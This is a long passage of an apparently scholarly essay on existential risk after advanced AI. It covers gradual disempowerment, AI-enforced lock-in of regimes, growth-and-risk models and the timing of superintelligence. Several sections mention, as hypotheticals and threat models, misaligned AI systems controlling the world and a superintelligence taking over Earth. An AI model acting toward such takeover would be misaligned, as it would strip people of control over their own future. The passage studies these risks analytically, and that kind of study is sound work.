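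Publishing the design is also only a partial safeguard. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote dishonest code for nuclear inspections that looked honest. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a real warhead. Peterson and colleagues admit that their proposal also depends on secure computers. Researchers have known most of the techniques needed to build them since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies have built trillions of dollars' worth of software on weaker foundations. Peterson and colleagues expect that after a major breach, organisations would probably spend more on familiar methods that don't work.

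According to Peterson and colleagues, even decentralised monitoring would have to be about as extensive as a pervasive surveillance state's to prevent biological attacks, because a dangerous laboratory can be very small. They cite the illegal drug trade as evidence of how much criminals can still hide from police. Their approach improves on a surveillance state by changing who can see the information and who can act on it, but it needs nearly as many sensors.

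### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control of their defences without a coup or a machine rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women, in part because the country depended on them to fight the First World War and keep the factories running.

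If AI did the work and the fighting, a government could live off taxes on automated industry and take less notice of its citizens. Companies that no longer needed workers could press for laws that suited them, and AI-made entertainment and news could persuade the public to accept those laws. Each change, such as replacing a slow official with a fast program, might look sensible at the time. The armed forces might still defend data centres and factories very well, because taxes on these funded them, but they would protect ordinary people only as long as somebody with influence insisted on it.

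However, people who do no work often keep their rights. Pensioners in democracies vote, own property and receive care, although no employer needs them. Norway remained a democracy after oil made its government rich. Citizens with trustworthy AI advisers might also notice much sooner than today's voters when an institution began to neglect them. This reply is persuasive for established democracies, at least for some decades, but less so for countries that automate under a dictator. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and pensioners have working children who expect to become pensioners themselves.

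Noticing the problem may not be enough, either, if any country that acts on it falls behind its rivals. Assadi calls the result an *evolutionary future*, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Farming spread across nearly the whole world even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. In the same way, the pressure on armies to stop waiting for human approval could continue until every surviving country had handed control to machines. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, competition between digital minds might remove their consciousness if it didn't help them do their jobs.

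Assadi argues that any of three conditions could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Countries could agree to restrain themselves without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a country could safely ignore what its rivals did. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without at least one of these, then, assuming that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems:

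*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage)

The second and third probabilities assume that the earlier conditions have already failed. Someone who gave each condition a two-thirds chance of holding would still put the risk at almost 4%. Assadi argues that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can dismiss the possibility, though he doesn't argue for particular numbers.

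Assadi acknowledges that modern societies can often ignore competition. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries poorer. He suspects this freedom is temporary. Rich countries can afford some inefficiency, and technology changes so quickly that competition has no time to eliminate practices that work badly with each new invention. If progress stalled or populations grew until people were poor again, competition would have more influence.

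The third condition is another reason to want AI to favour defence, because a country that is hard to conquer has less need to copy its rivals. World government might be the surest way to stop the drift, but it also increases the danger of tyranny the most. Assadi thinks cooperation between states may be the more promising way to reduce the risk. He also leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, since competition has produced much of what people value in today's world.

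### Values that could last for millions of years

Tyrannies have always ended eventually. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one and gave his monuments names that promised permanence. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Regimes have usually changed because foreigners invaded, leaders died, soldiers switched sides, or new technologies favoured new ideas. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove all of these causes and so make it possible to lock in a regime for millions of years. Their argument assumes only that AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a human. They say little about how likely anyone is to attempt this.

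The first step is to preserve an institution's values. Writing preserves them badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about gene editing. An institution could instead store whole AI minds that had discussed its principles with the founders at length, and consult them when new questions arose. Computers can correct random errors in stored data almost perfectly by keeping extra copies. If the copies were far enough apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

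Next, the institution has to stay loyal to those values. Human officials have ambitions of their own, and they grow old and die. AI officials would not age or die, but learning new things might gradually change their aims. The institution could therefore keep resetting them to a tested state, or wake an unused copy of the original to judge a difficult case. It could also have many copies vote on important decisions. Suppose each copy independently makes the wrong choice 1% of the time, and the institution makes one major decision a day for a million years. With one copy deciding, it would get about 3.7 million decisions wrong. With a majority vote among five, it would get about 3,600 wrong, and with eleven, probably none.

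The eleven judges may not be independent, because a persuasive new moral argument might change all their minds at once. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently conservative institution could forbid its AI systems to consider such arguments, or could halt philosophy and technology altogether. They hope few institutions would want to do either.

For the last step, keeping enemies from destroying the institution, they assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then make enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone who might build a rival or a weapon of mass destruction. Natural disasters would hardly threaten it. Ord estimates the natural risk to humanity at about one in 10,000 per century, which would give humans a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems would do better, because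 they can't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the Sun. But none of this protects people, who could all starve during a decade of darkness that left the institution intact.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid and the middle one less certain, because no one can list every way an AI system's aims might drift. They are most confident that an institution could last millions of years on Earth, since it could do so without any progress. They think it is more likely than not that an institution could last trillions of years, unless it meets a powerful alien civilisation.

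The alignment problem is the most obvious weakness in the argument, but lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of it. The AI systems need not be smarter than humans, and they can be slow and expensive because a dominant institution could ban any competitors. If even that version proves too hard, the likely alternative is a world controlled by misaligned AI systems, rather than one with ordinary human politics.

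The same stability could protect either a good institution or a terrible one. An institution that permanently prevented anyone from using a civilisation-ending weapon would provide the lasting low risk that Ord calls existential security. It could also stop any later tyrant from making a worse order permanent. But a regime that enslaved most of its population, or failed to recognise that some kinds of mind could suffer, could use the same methods to survive, and its survival would be an existential catastrophe.

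A civilisation may not be able to avoid all lock-in for long. If it has even a 0.1% chance each year of entering some permanent state, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99% chance within 5,000. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think it plausible that a good institution would be stable against all changes except those that people endorse, such as the results of democratic votes or moral reflection.

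Germany has a mild version of this. Its 1949 constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or human dignity, but allows the German people to replace the whole constitution by a free decision. AI enforcement would make the ban much stronger and raise the question of what counts as a free decision. Finnveden and colleagues describe a regime that wants to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different regime, the existing one would have to give up one of those aims.

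Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it to last forever. AI might speed up technology and politics so much that leaders faced several revolutions in a lifetime, and they might build a more stable order to survive. Most of the expense would come at the start, in setting up ways to inspect AI systems and enforce international agreements. An order built to last fifty years might then need little extra spending to last for thousands, and each generation of leaders would have its own reasons to extend it.

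## Would greater wealth bring risk down, and would it stay down?

An order that lasts for thousands of years protects people only if they face little danger under it, because even a small yearly risk adds up. A post-AI civilisation could be safer than today's for a century or two and still be unlikely to last for thousands of years. It would be likely to last that long only if its risk fell a long way and stayed low.

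Humanity's chance of lasting ten centuries is only about 11% at a constant 20% per century, but it rises to 0.8 × 0.999⁹, or about 79%, if the risk falls to 0.1% after the first century. Thorstad models futures of this kind in *High risk, low reward*. A perilous period lasts *N* centuries, each with risk *r*, and every later century has a much lower risk *s*. If each century of human life is worth *v*, the expected value of the future is:

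[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] × *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* + (1 − *r*)^*N* × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

The chance of getting through the perilous period is (1 − *r*)^*N*. The formula uses this chance to take a weighted average of the value of a future stuck at the high risk and the value of one that has reached the low risk.

With *r* at 20% and *s* at 0.1%, a perilous period of one century gives an expected value of 800 centuries. That drops to about 111 if the period lasts ten centuries, or to 80 if it lasts one century but the later risk is 1%. A high expected value therefore requires the danger to end soon and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad compares a 20% daily chance of dying over one weekend with the same daily chance for a whole year. Someone has good reason to put great effort into surviving the weekend, but if the danger lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well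 enjoy the time left.

The same numbers determine how much people gain by reducing risk now. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | Perilous period of 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

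Even at a risk of 0.1% per century, civilisation would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. For a 50% chance, the risk would have to be about 0.007% per century, or one in 14,000. Ord's estimate of the natural risk alone is slightly higher, at one in 10,000 per century.

People who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why.

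### How wealth could make people safer

Countries often put up with dirty air while they industrialise and clean it up once they are richer. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution an environmental Kuznets curve. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk. In his model, workers and researchers can produce either consumer goods or safety, and a society that grows rich enough moves its effort towards safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety". Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that.

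A later version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, uses a simpler model, in which a single planner decides how much consumption the world gives up for safety. The hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ × *A*^α × *x*^β

Here δ is the chance of existential catastrophe per year, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most people could consume. People consume a share *x* of that maximum, between 0 and 1, and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous ways of making things or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how fast risk rises as technology improves, and β measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption.

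Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the risk doubles. If they consume only as much as before, *x* falls to a half and the risk halves, because 2 × (½)² = ½. If they consume about 71% of what they can, the risk does not change and they still consume 41% more than before. Growth therefore lets people become both richer and safer, provided β is greater than α.

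Their choice of safety depends on how much they want further consumption. A third number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less to welfare than the last, and welfare approaches a ceiling. The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1% more against the added chance of losing the future. As people get richer, that benefit shrinks towards zero, while the value of the future levels off at a large amount, so the planner tolerates less and less risk.

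Early on, when extra consumption is worth more and the future less, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so risk rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the path of risk from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, assuming 2% annual growth, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year in 2024, peaks at nearly 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. Counting from 2024, this gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

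If technology stopped improving, the annual risk of catastrophe would stay above zero, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years. Going back to the technology of 1924 wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the past century again, including its nuclear standoffs.

The strongest argument that an AI boom would make civilisation safer is that faster growth would shorten the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ten years ahead in 2024 would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If growth became ten times faster and everything else in their model stayed the same, the chance would rise from 65% to at least 96%.

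### Values that reverse the result

If γ is below 1, people's appetite for more consumption fades too slowly as they get richer, so the hazard rate settles above zero and catastrophe is eventually certain. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from economic research, so the favourable case, where γ is above 1, is plausible. But that research concerns ordinary changes in income, not a society hundreds of times richer.

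Wealth also doesn't help if β is no greater than α, because people could then put all the gains from each new technology into safety without reducing the risk. An extreme example would be a technology that nobody could defend against. Aschenbrenner similarly warns in his original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy greatly increases the danger and research quickly becomes less productive.

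Even in the favourable case, wealth reduces risk slowly. With the simulation's values, potential consumption has to grow about 32-fold to halve the hazard rate, though eightfold growth would be enough if γ were 2. Cutting the rate from its peak to 0.1% per century takes about 50-billion-fold growth, or some 1,200 years at 2% a year. By then people would be consuming less than a millionth of what their technology allowed, though they would still be thousands of times richer than today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their values to make the curve easy to see, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show how much growth the argument may need.

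Growth on that scale may be impossible. Thorstad notes that 2.1% annual growth would bring income per head to more than $10^100 within 110 centuries. If technology reached its limits after a 400-fold rise from the peak, the risk in the simulation would stay at roughly 4% per century. That is lower than most estimates of today's risk but far too high for a long future. AI could bring technology to those limits sooner, but it wouldn't change the risk there.

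The result also changes if the danger comes from making discoveries rather than living with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include the speed of technological change, raised to a power ζ, in the hazard rate. Suppose policy doesn't respond. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk whenever people make it, so faster growth doesn't change the total risk. Faster growth makes catastrophe more likely if ζ is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

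Once people are giving up consumption for safety, faster growth in the simulation lowers the total risk unless ζ is at least 5. This result is partly because, in the model, one safety measure can cover any number of experiments. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, since every laboratory needs its own.

In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that stopping growth permanently can lower the risk from new discoveries (quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). But if existing technology carries any risk, the growth rate that minimises total risk is above zero. They conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

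### Does growth driven by AI fit the model?

AI could supply the wealth, but other parts of the model fit a civilisation reshaped by AI badly. The model's planner chooses how much risk to accept on behalf of everyone who bears it. If one state or an AI ruled, whoever made that choice might expect to survive disasters that killed most people, and so would have less reason to pay for safety. People could also become poorer while the economy grew, if the owners of the machines kept the proceeds.

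The planner also adjusts policy at once. If governments instead took ten years to respond to a new danger, technology would be 22% more advanced by the time they acted at 2% growth, and nearly 14 times as advanced at 30% growth, the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner consider for an AI economy. Growth that fast would help only if AI also made governments respond faster.

The argument for faster growth depends on protective technologies speeding up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. In that case, humanity can survive if technology grows slowly, but speeding it up makes catastrophe certain. An AI boom might look like this if software designed new pathogens in days while ventilation systems and vaccine factories took as long to build as they do now.

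AI might weaken the link between wealth and caution. Richer people have less reason to take risks for extra consumption, because a second car adds less to life than a first. If AI made it possible to buy something with no obvious limit to its value, such as extra centuries of healthy life, people might keep taking risks to get it. But people who expected to live for centuries would also have more to lose, which could make them more cautious instead.

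### What disaster deaths show

Natural disasters provide the best historical evidence that wealth makes people safer. The economist Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths across dozens of countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones, but fewer of their people died. He estimated that a country of 100 million people would have about 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per head rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Giuseppe Formetta and Luc Feyen later found that the death rate among people exposed to weather disasters fell by a factor of 6.5 between the 1980s and the decade ending in 2016.

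In early 2010, an earthquake in Haiti killed at least 100,000 people, while one in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed around 500 people. Chile was much richer and enforced strict building codes, but the Haitian earthquake also struck much closer to a capital city.

Some of this record follows a Kuznets curve. Derek Kellenberg and Ahmed Mobarak found that deaths from floods, landslides and windstorms rose with income up to roughly $5,000 a head, then fell. As poor countries develop, people crowd into cities and onto coasts before they can afford good protection. Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper found a similar pattern in road deaths, so it isn't limited to natural hazards.

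Wealth isn't always the main reason risk falls, however. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. Cyclone Sidr killed about 3,400 there in 2007, when the country was still poor. Cheap warnings, concrete shelters and volunteers on bicycles accounted for much of the drop in deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt that the disaster record carries over to weapons and AI. Arsenals can become more powerful as countries get richer, while earthquakes don't. Between 1949 and 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union became much richer, and their combined stockpile grew from a few hundred nuclear warheads to more than 60,000. Disasters also happen often enough for people to learn from them, and survivors and unharmed neighbours can help. Nobody could recover from an existential catastrophe and prepare better for the next one.

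A driver who buys a safer car gets much of the protection, and so does a country that builds better roads. Existential safety is different because a country that gives up a dangerous weapon or technology bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with the world. The historical record therefore supports the claim that rich people want more safety, but it is much weaker evidence that rich countries will cooperate to provide it.

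### Who would pay?

Thorstad calls the wealth argument one of the best for expecting a time of perils to end, but he doubts that it succeeds. In Aschenbrenner's original model, consumption drives the risk. Thorstad objects that pessimists about survival worry mainly about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from advances in technology and wouldn't become safer if people consumed less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model answers this, because in it technology raises the hazard rate directly and the planner can restrict how people use it.

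Another of his objections, which applies to both models, is that research meant to make people safer can create new dangers. For example, anyone who could push a large asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Since large asteroids hardly ever hit the Earth, the military uses of this technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids. In the newer model, giving up more consumption always reduces risk, so it leaves out safety projects that backfire.

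Thorstad also objects that the planner behaves far better than real governments do. Each country would rather let others pay for global safety, and future generations can't vote. For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose twenty equal countries in the model each decide how much consumption to give up, and each counts only the benefit to its own people. With the simulation's other values unchanged, this lack of cooperation delays the peak in the hazard rate by about a century and raises it from nearly 0.2% a year to around 1.6%. Growing wealth still brings the rate down afterwards, but humanity's chance of survival falls from 65% to about 2%.

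Rivalry between countries can be a worse problem than free-riding. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, one commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they become. A government that expects to lose its independence has little reason to hold back because its citizens already have enough. The commenter adds that if those conflicts were solved, the world could have high consumption and very low risk anyway. On this view, growth matters much less than whether governments can make agreements they trust.

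Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede to critics that bad policy can reduce or overturn the benefit of faster growth, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also deny that their argument counts against regulation, because in their model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Wisdom and other planets

Wealth might matter less than good judgement. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a young person who could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why humanity should become wiser soon or how that would reduce risk enough.

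He tests the idea on global unity. If people in a country with 5% of the world's population began to care about everyone, not only their fellow citizens, they would care about twenty times as many people. For India or China, each with more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. In the growth model, with the simulation's values, a twentyfold increase in concern for survival reduces the hazard rate by a factor of about 11. That would be a large reduction, but cutting the risk from 20% per century to 0.1% requires a factor of 200.

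Patience has similar limits. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and citizens' assemblies could do the same. But Thorstad expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are. AI tools for forecasting and negotiation might help by making cooperation easier without requiring people to become more virtuous, but the improvement would have to be enormous.

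Settling other planets is another proposed way to reduce the risk. A single disaster is unlikely to destroy several worlds with different governments and separate supplies, and Sagan thought every civilisation would have to travel into space to survive. Thorstad agrees that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But natural risks make up very little of the total. Ord estimates natural existential risk at one in 10,000 per century and total existential risk at one in six, so eliminating the natural risk would reduce the total from 16.67% to 16.66%.

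Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then fail to defeat a few colonists on Mars. A group able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen might also be able to send it to another planet. Settlements around other stars would be better protected, since a threat that can't travel faster than light might take years to reach them. But settling many star systems would probably take millennia, which is too long to end a short time of perils. Some scholars think space settlement would increase the danger, for instance by giving people new reasons and means to fight.

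An automated economy could build settlements on other planets much sooner than people could. The settlements would be most useful against disasters that can't spread between planets, as long as each one could survive without supplies from Earth. They would help least if they all ran on copies of the same AI.

### Could aligned AI end the danger?

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside what may be the strongest argument for a safer future, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says this depends on questions about AI that are too difficult to address in one paper. His objections to the arguments from wealth, wisdom and space settlement therefore don't show that a post-AI civilisation would remain in danger.

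Thorstad's later work is relevant to this argument but doesn't settle it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves in a rapid explosion of ability. He argues that new ideas tend to get harder to find, and that slow steps such as making chips would hold back the rest. He was still making this case in October 2025, in the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. If he is right, AI is less likely to become powerful enough to end the danger soon, but also less likely to cause a catastrophe itself. *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, another of his papers, argues, according to a summary, that leading models greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. That paper broadly assumes there is no time of perils, so it doesn't test whether AI could end one.

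In *Charting the Precipice* (2023), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, David Bernard lists 18 premises behind the claim that reducing existential risk, especially from AI, is overwhelmingly valuable. Many concern ethics or whether future lives would be good. Five concern whether aligned AI would bring risk down and keep it down.

The AI has to be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks. A supervolcanic eruption is easier to predict than to stop, and preventing wars between great powers may be harder still. With engineered pathogens, either defence has to be roughly as easy as attack, or the AI has to stop people from using them as weapons. Stopping people might require more surveillance than they would accept. Developers may also have to limit an AI's abilities to keep it aligned, which would make it less able to protect people.

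Aligned AI also has to prevent anyone from building a misaligned system later. This is easiest if one AI or one government dominates, and it might require people to give up important freedoms.

The AI then has to stay aligned indefinitely, through every upgrade and every attempt to corrupt it. Lock-in could help keep its aims stable, but it would also make any mistake in them harder to correct.

Bad actors must never gain control of it, since even a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

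Finally, people or their AI systems must be able to recognise any unknown danger and prepare for it before it strikes. Bernard points out that technological progress may never end, in which case new threats could always appear.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 24%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. But the premises are probably connected, since an AI capable enough to handle pandemics and wars is also more likely to be able to stop a misaligned rival. Bernard warns that multiplying probabilities in this way can make almost any long argument look weak. The premises also aren't all strictly necessary, since a small failure in one might not cause a catastrophe.

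He also describes futures in which aligned AI arrives but the danger continues. AI might make people richer without making them much safer. It might advance other risky technologies, such as bioengineering, faster than anyone could learn to manage them. Or it might help humanity survive the present dangers, but people would face a worse one centuries later.

These premises are demanding because they must hold indefinitely. Suppose each of the five premises can fail independently in any century after the transition, and any failure is fatal. To keep the total risk at 0.1% per century, each would have to fail less than about once in 5,000 centuries on average. Engineers might achieve that for data storage, but nobody has a comparable record of keeping a powerful institution honest.

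Supporters of the AI argument reply that they don't need certainty. One supporter quoted by Bernard thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robust state, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources. If risk is 20% for one century and then has an even chance of falling to 0.1% per century, humanity has about a 45% chance of lasting ten centuries. That is halfway between the 11% chance if risk stays at 20% per century and the 79% chance if it is certain to fall.

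Humanity's chance of surviving for a million years comes almost entirely from the possibility that AI makes civilisation extremely safe. If there is a 10% chance that the later risk falls to one in 100,000 per century, humanity has about a 7% chance of lasting that long. It has almost no chance if the risk stays constant at 20% per century.

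## Does the answer depend on the order and speed of change?

AI could arrive too late to stop some other invention from destroying civilisation, or before anyone knows how to make AI safe.

Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come once with a transition. The speed of a transition may hardly affect its step risk. As Bostrom points out, running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Delaying superintelligence prolongs exposure to the state risks of the present world, but it can reduce the step risk if people use the time to learn how to build it safely.

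### Which invention should come first?

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies. His main example was advanced nanotechnology, which people could use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help people deal with nanotechnology, whereas in the reverse order they would have to survive nanotechnology without that help and then survive superintelligence too. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the same reasoning to asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, which a superintelligence could make almost harmless. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risk from superintelligence, because it wouldn't make AI easier to align and might speed up its development by providing better computers.

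*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses Ord's estimates to quantify the effect of order. On those estimates, existential risk this century is 10% from AI and about 8% from engineered pandemics and other new man-made dangers combined. Facing both would mean a total risk of about 18%. If aligned AI came first and removed the other dangers, the total would be 10%.

Building superintelligence sooner could easily cancel that gain. The same paper's guess is that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If so, building it eight years sooner would add eight points to that risk, as much as the better order removes.

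Genetic engineering that made people more intelligent might be an exception to the rule that AI should come first. Smarter researchers would speed up both AI and alignment, but alignment might gain more, because engineers can improve AI by trial and error while alignment may have to work the first time. If AI keeps advancing quickly, though, the first people engineered this way would probably still be children when advanced AI arrived.

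A more basic difficulty with putting superintelligence first is that AI would bring the other technologies closer. Bostrom himself expected in 2003 that a superintelligence would quickly develop every foreseeable technology, including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the effects of fitting a century of progress into a decade. The century from 1925 brought penicillin, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb. AI systems well short of superintelligence might help people design pathogens, in which case engineered pandemics would come first, whatever order anyone had planned.

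So superintelligence has to arrive early and also keep the technologies it makes possible out of the wrong hands. If aligned AI only halved the 8% risk from other technologies, the total risk would be about 14%, and the better order would have half the benefit it otherwise would.

### What a delay costs

If the background risk is 0.1% a year, slightly more than what remains of Ord's estimate after subtracting the risk from unaligned AI, the chance of existential catastrophe over 20 years is about 2%. A 20-year delay therefore lowers the overall risk only if it cuts the risk of the transition by about two percentage points. A smaller cut is enough if the transition is very dangerous. At a transition risk of 50%, the cut needs to be only about one point, because half of the civilisations that perished while waiting would have perished in the transition anyway.

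This calculation assumes that the transition leads to a perfectly safe civilisation. The answer changes if it doesn't, as these chances of surviving one century show:

| Yearly risk after the transition | Transition now, at 10% risk | In 20 years, at 9% risk | In 20 years, at 7% risk | No transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 89.2% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.1%, the same as before | 81.4% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 90.5% |
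| 0.2% | 73.7% | 76.0% | 77.7% | 90.5% |

If the later civilisation is perfectly safe, a one-point improvement doesn't justify the wait but a three-point improvement does. If it is no safer than today's, waiting doesn't lower the chance of survival, because people face the same yearly risk before and after the transition. Any improvement then justifies a delay, and never making the transition is safest. If the later civilisation is more dangerous than today's, waiting raises the chance of survival even if people learn nothing.

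As a rule of thumb, the risk added by a delay is its length in years multiplied by how much AI would lower the yearly risk. If AI only halved the background risk, a 20-year delay would add one percentage point of risk, instead of the two it would add if AI removed that risk entirely. People who expect AI to make the world extremely safe therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they also think more time would do little to make the transition safer.

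Over a thousand years, the top row would clearly favour making the transition now, with a 90% chance of survival against 37% without it.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to stop waiting. People should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to their chance of survival than another year of background risk takes away. If the background risk is δ a year, safety work reduces the transition risk at a yearly rate *r*, and the later civilisation is perfectly safe, they should go ahead once the transition risk has fallen to:

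δ/(δ + *r*)

If δ is 0.1% and the transition risk falls by a tenth each year (so *r* is about 0.105), the threshold is just under 1%. A transition risk that starts at 10% takes about 22 years to fall that far. But a government that put its own yearly chance of destruction at 1% would accept a transition risk of nearly 9%, and would wait less than a year and a half. Frightened rulers therefore have reason to go ahead long before it is best for humanity, so easing tension between great powers might do as much to prevent a reckless launch as a technical advance would.

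Whether it is safer to delay advanced AI depends heavily on the background risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* puts the state risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, at only about 0.003% a year. If a year of alignment research cut the risk from AI by one percentage point, it would remove some 300 times as much risk as the wait added, and people could wait for centuries. Including the 8% risk from other new technologies raises the risk added by waiting to roughly 0.08% a year, still far below one point. But the one-point figure comes from a guess that the risk from AI started at 50% in 2022 and would fall steadily to almost nothing over 50 years. Returns on research usually diminish, so at some point another year of waiting would add more risk than it removed.

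Some people think Bostrom's 2014 book underestimated the background risk. In *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's discussion of the book, Kenzi Amodei raises the "Great Filter", whatever keeps the visible universe empty of other civilisations. A hostile AI is a poor candidate, because it could spread through space after destroying its makers. If most civilisations destroy themselves, something other than AI may be responsible. This argument is weak evidence, however, because the universe would look just as empty if life hardly ever began.

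### Hurry, then pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when building superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, the comparison some writers use, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die without better medicine.

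His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. In that case, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that AI kills everyone is below 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

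When Bostrom lets people wait for safety to improve, the rule is almost the same as the one above, but the background risk is each person's chance of dying, about 2.5% a year. If transition risk again falls by a tenth each year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. Starting from 50%, they would wait nine years. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival, who faced a background risk of 0.1% a year, would wait 38 years. People with these different concerns could agree on every fact about AI and still choose launch dates nearly three decades apart, because only the first group counts deaths from old age.

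Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases, before and after a system that could transform the world exists. He expects safety work to go fastest just after such a system appears, when researchers can test the actual machine and use its help. The best gains might come within weeks or months, with good progress for another year or so and much less afterwards. In many versions of the model, people should therefore move quickly until they have the system, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. The length of the pause should depend on test results. With Bostrom's tests, researchers can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

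Critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mainly object that it leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Someone who cares about everybody who might live later would judge a 19% chance of extinction very differently. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on such a view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In his introduction to the forum version of the paper, he writes that he had planned to include that analysis but left it out for length, and that any overall judgement would have to take other important factors into account.

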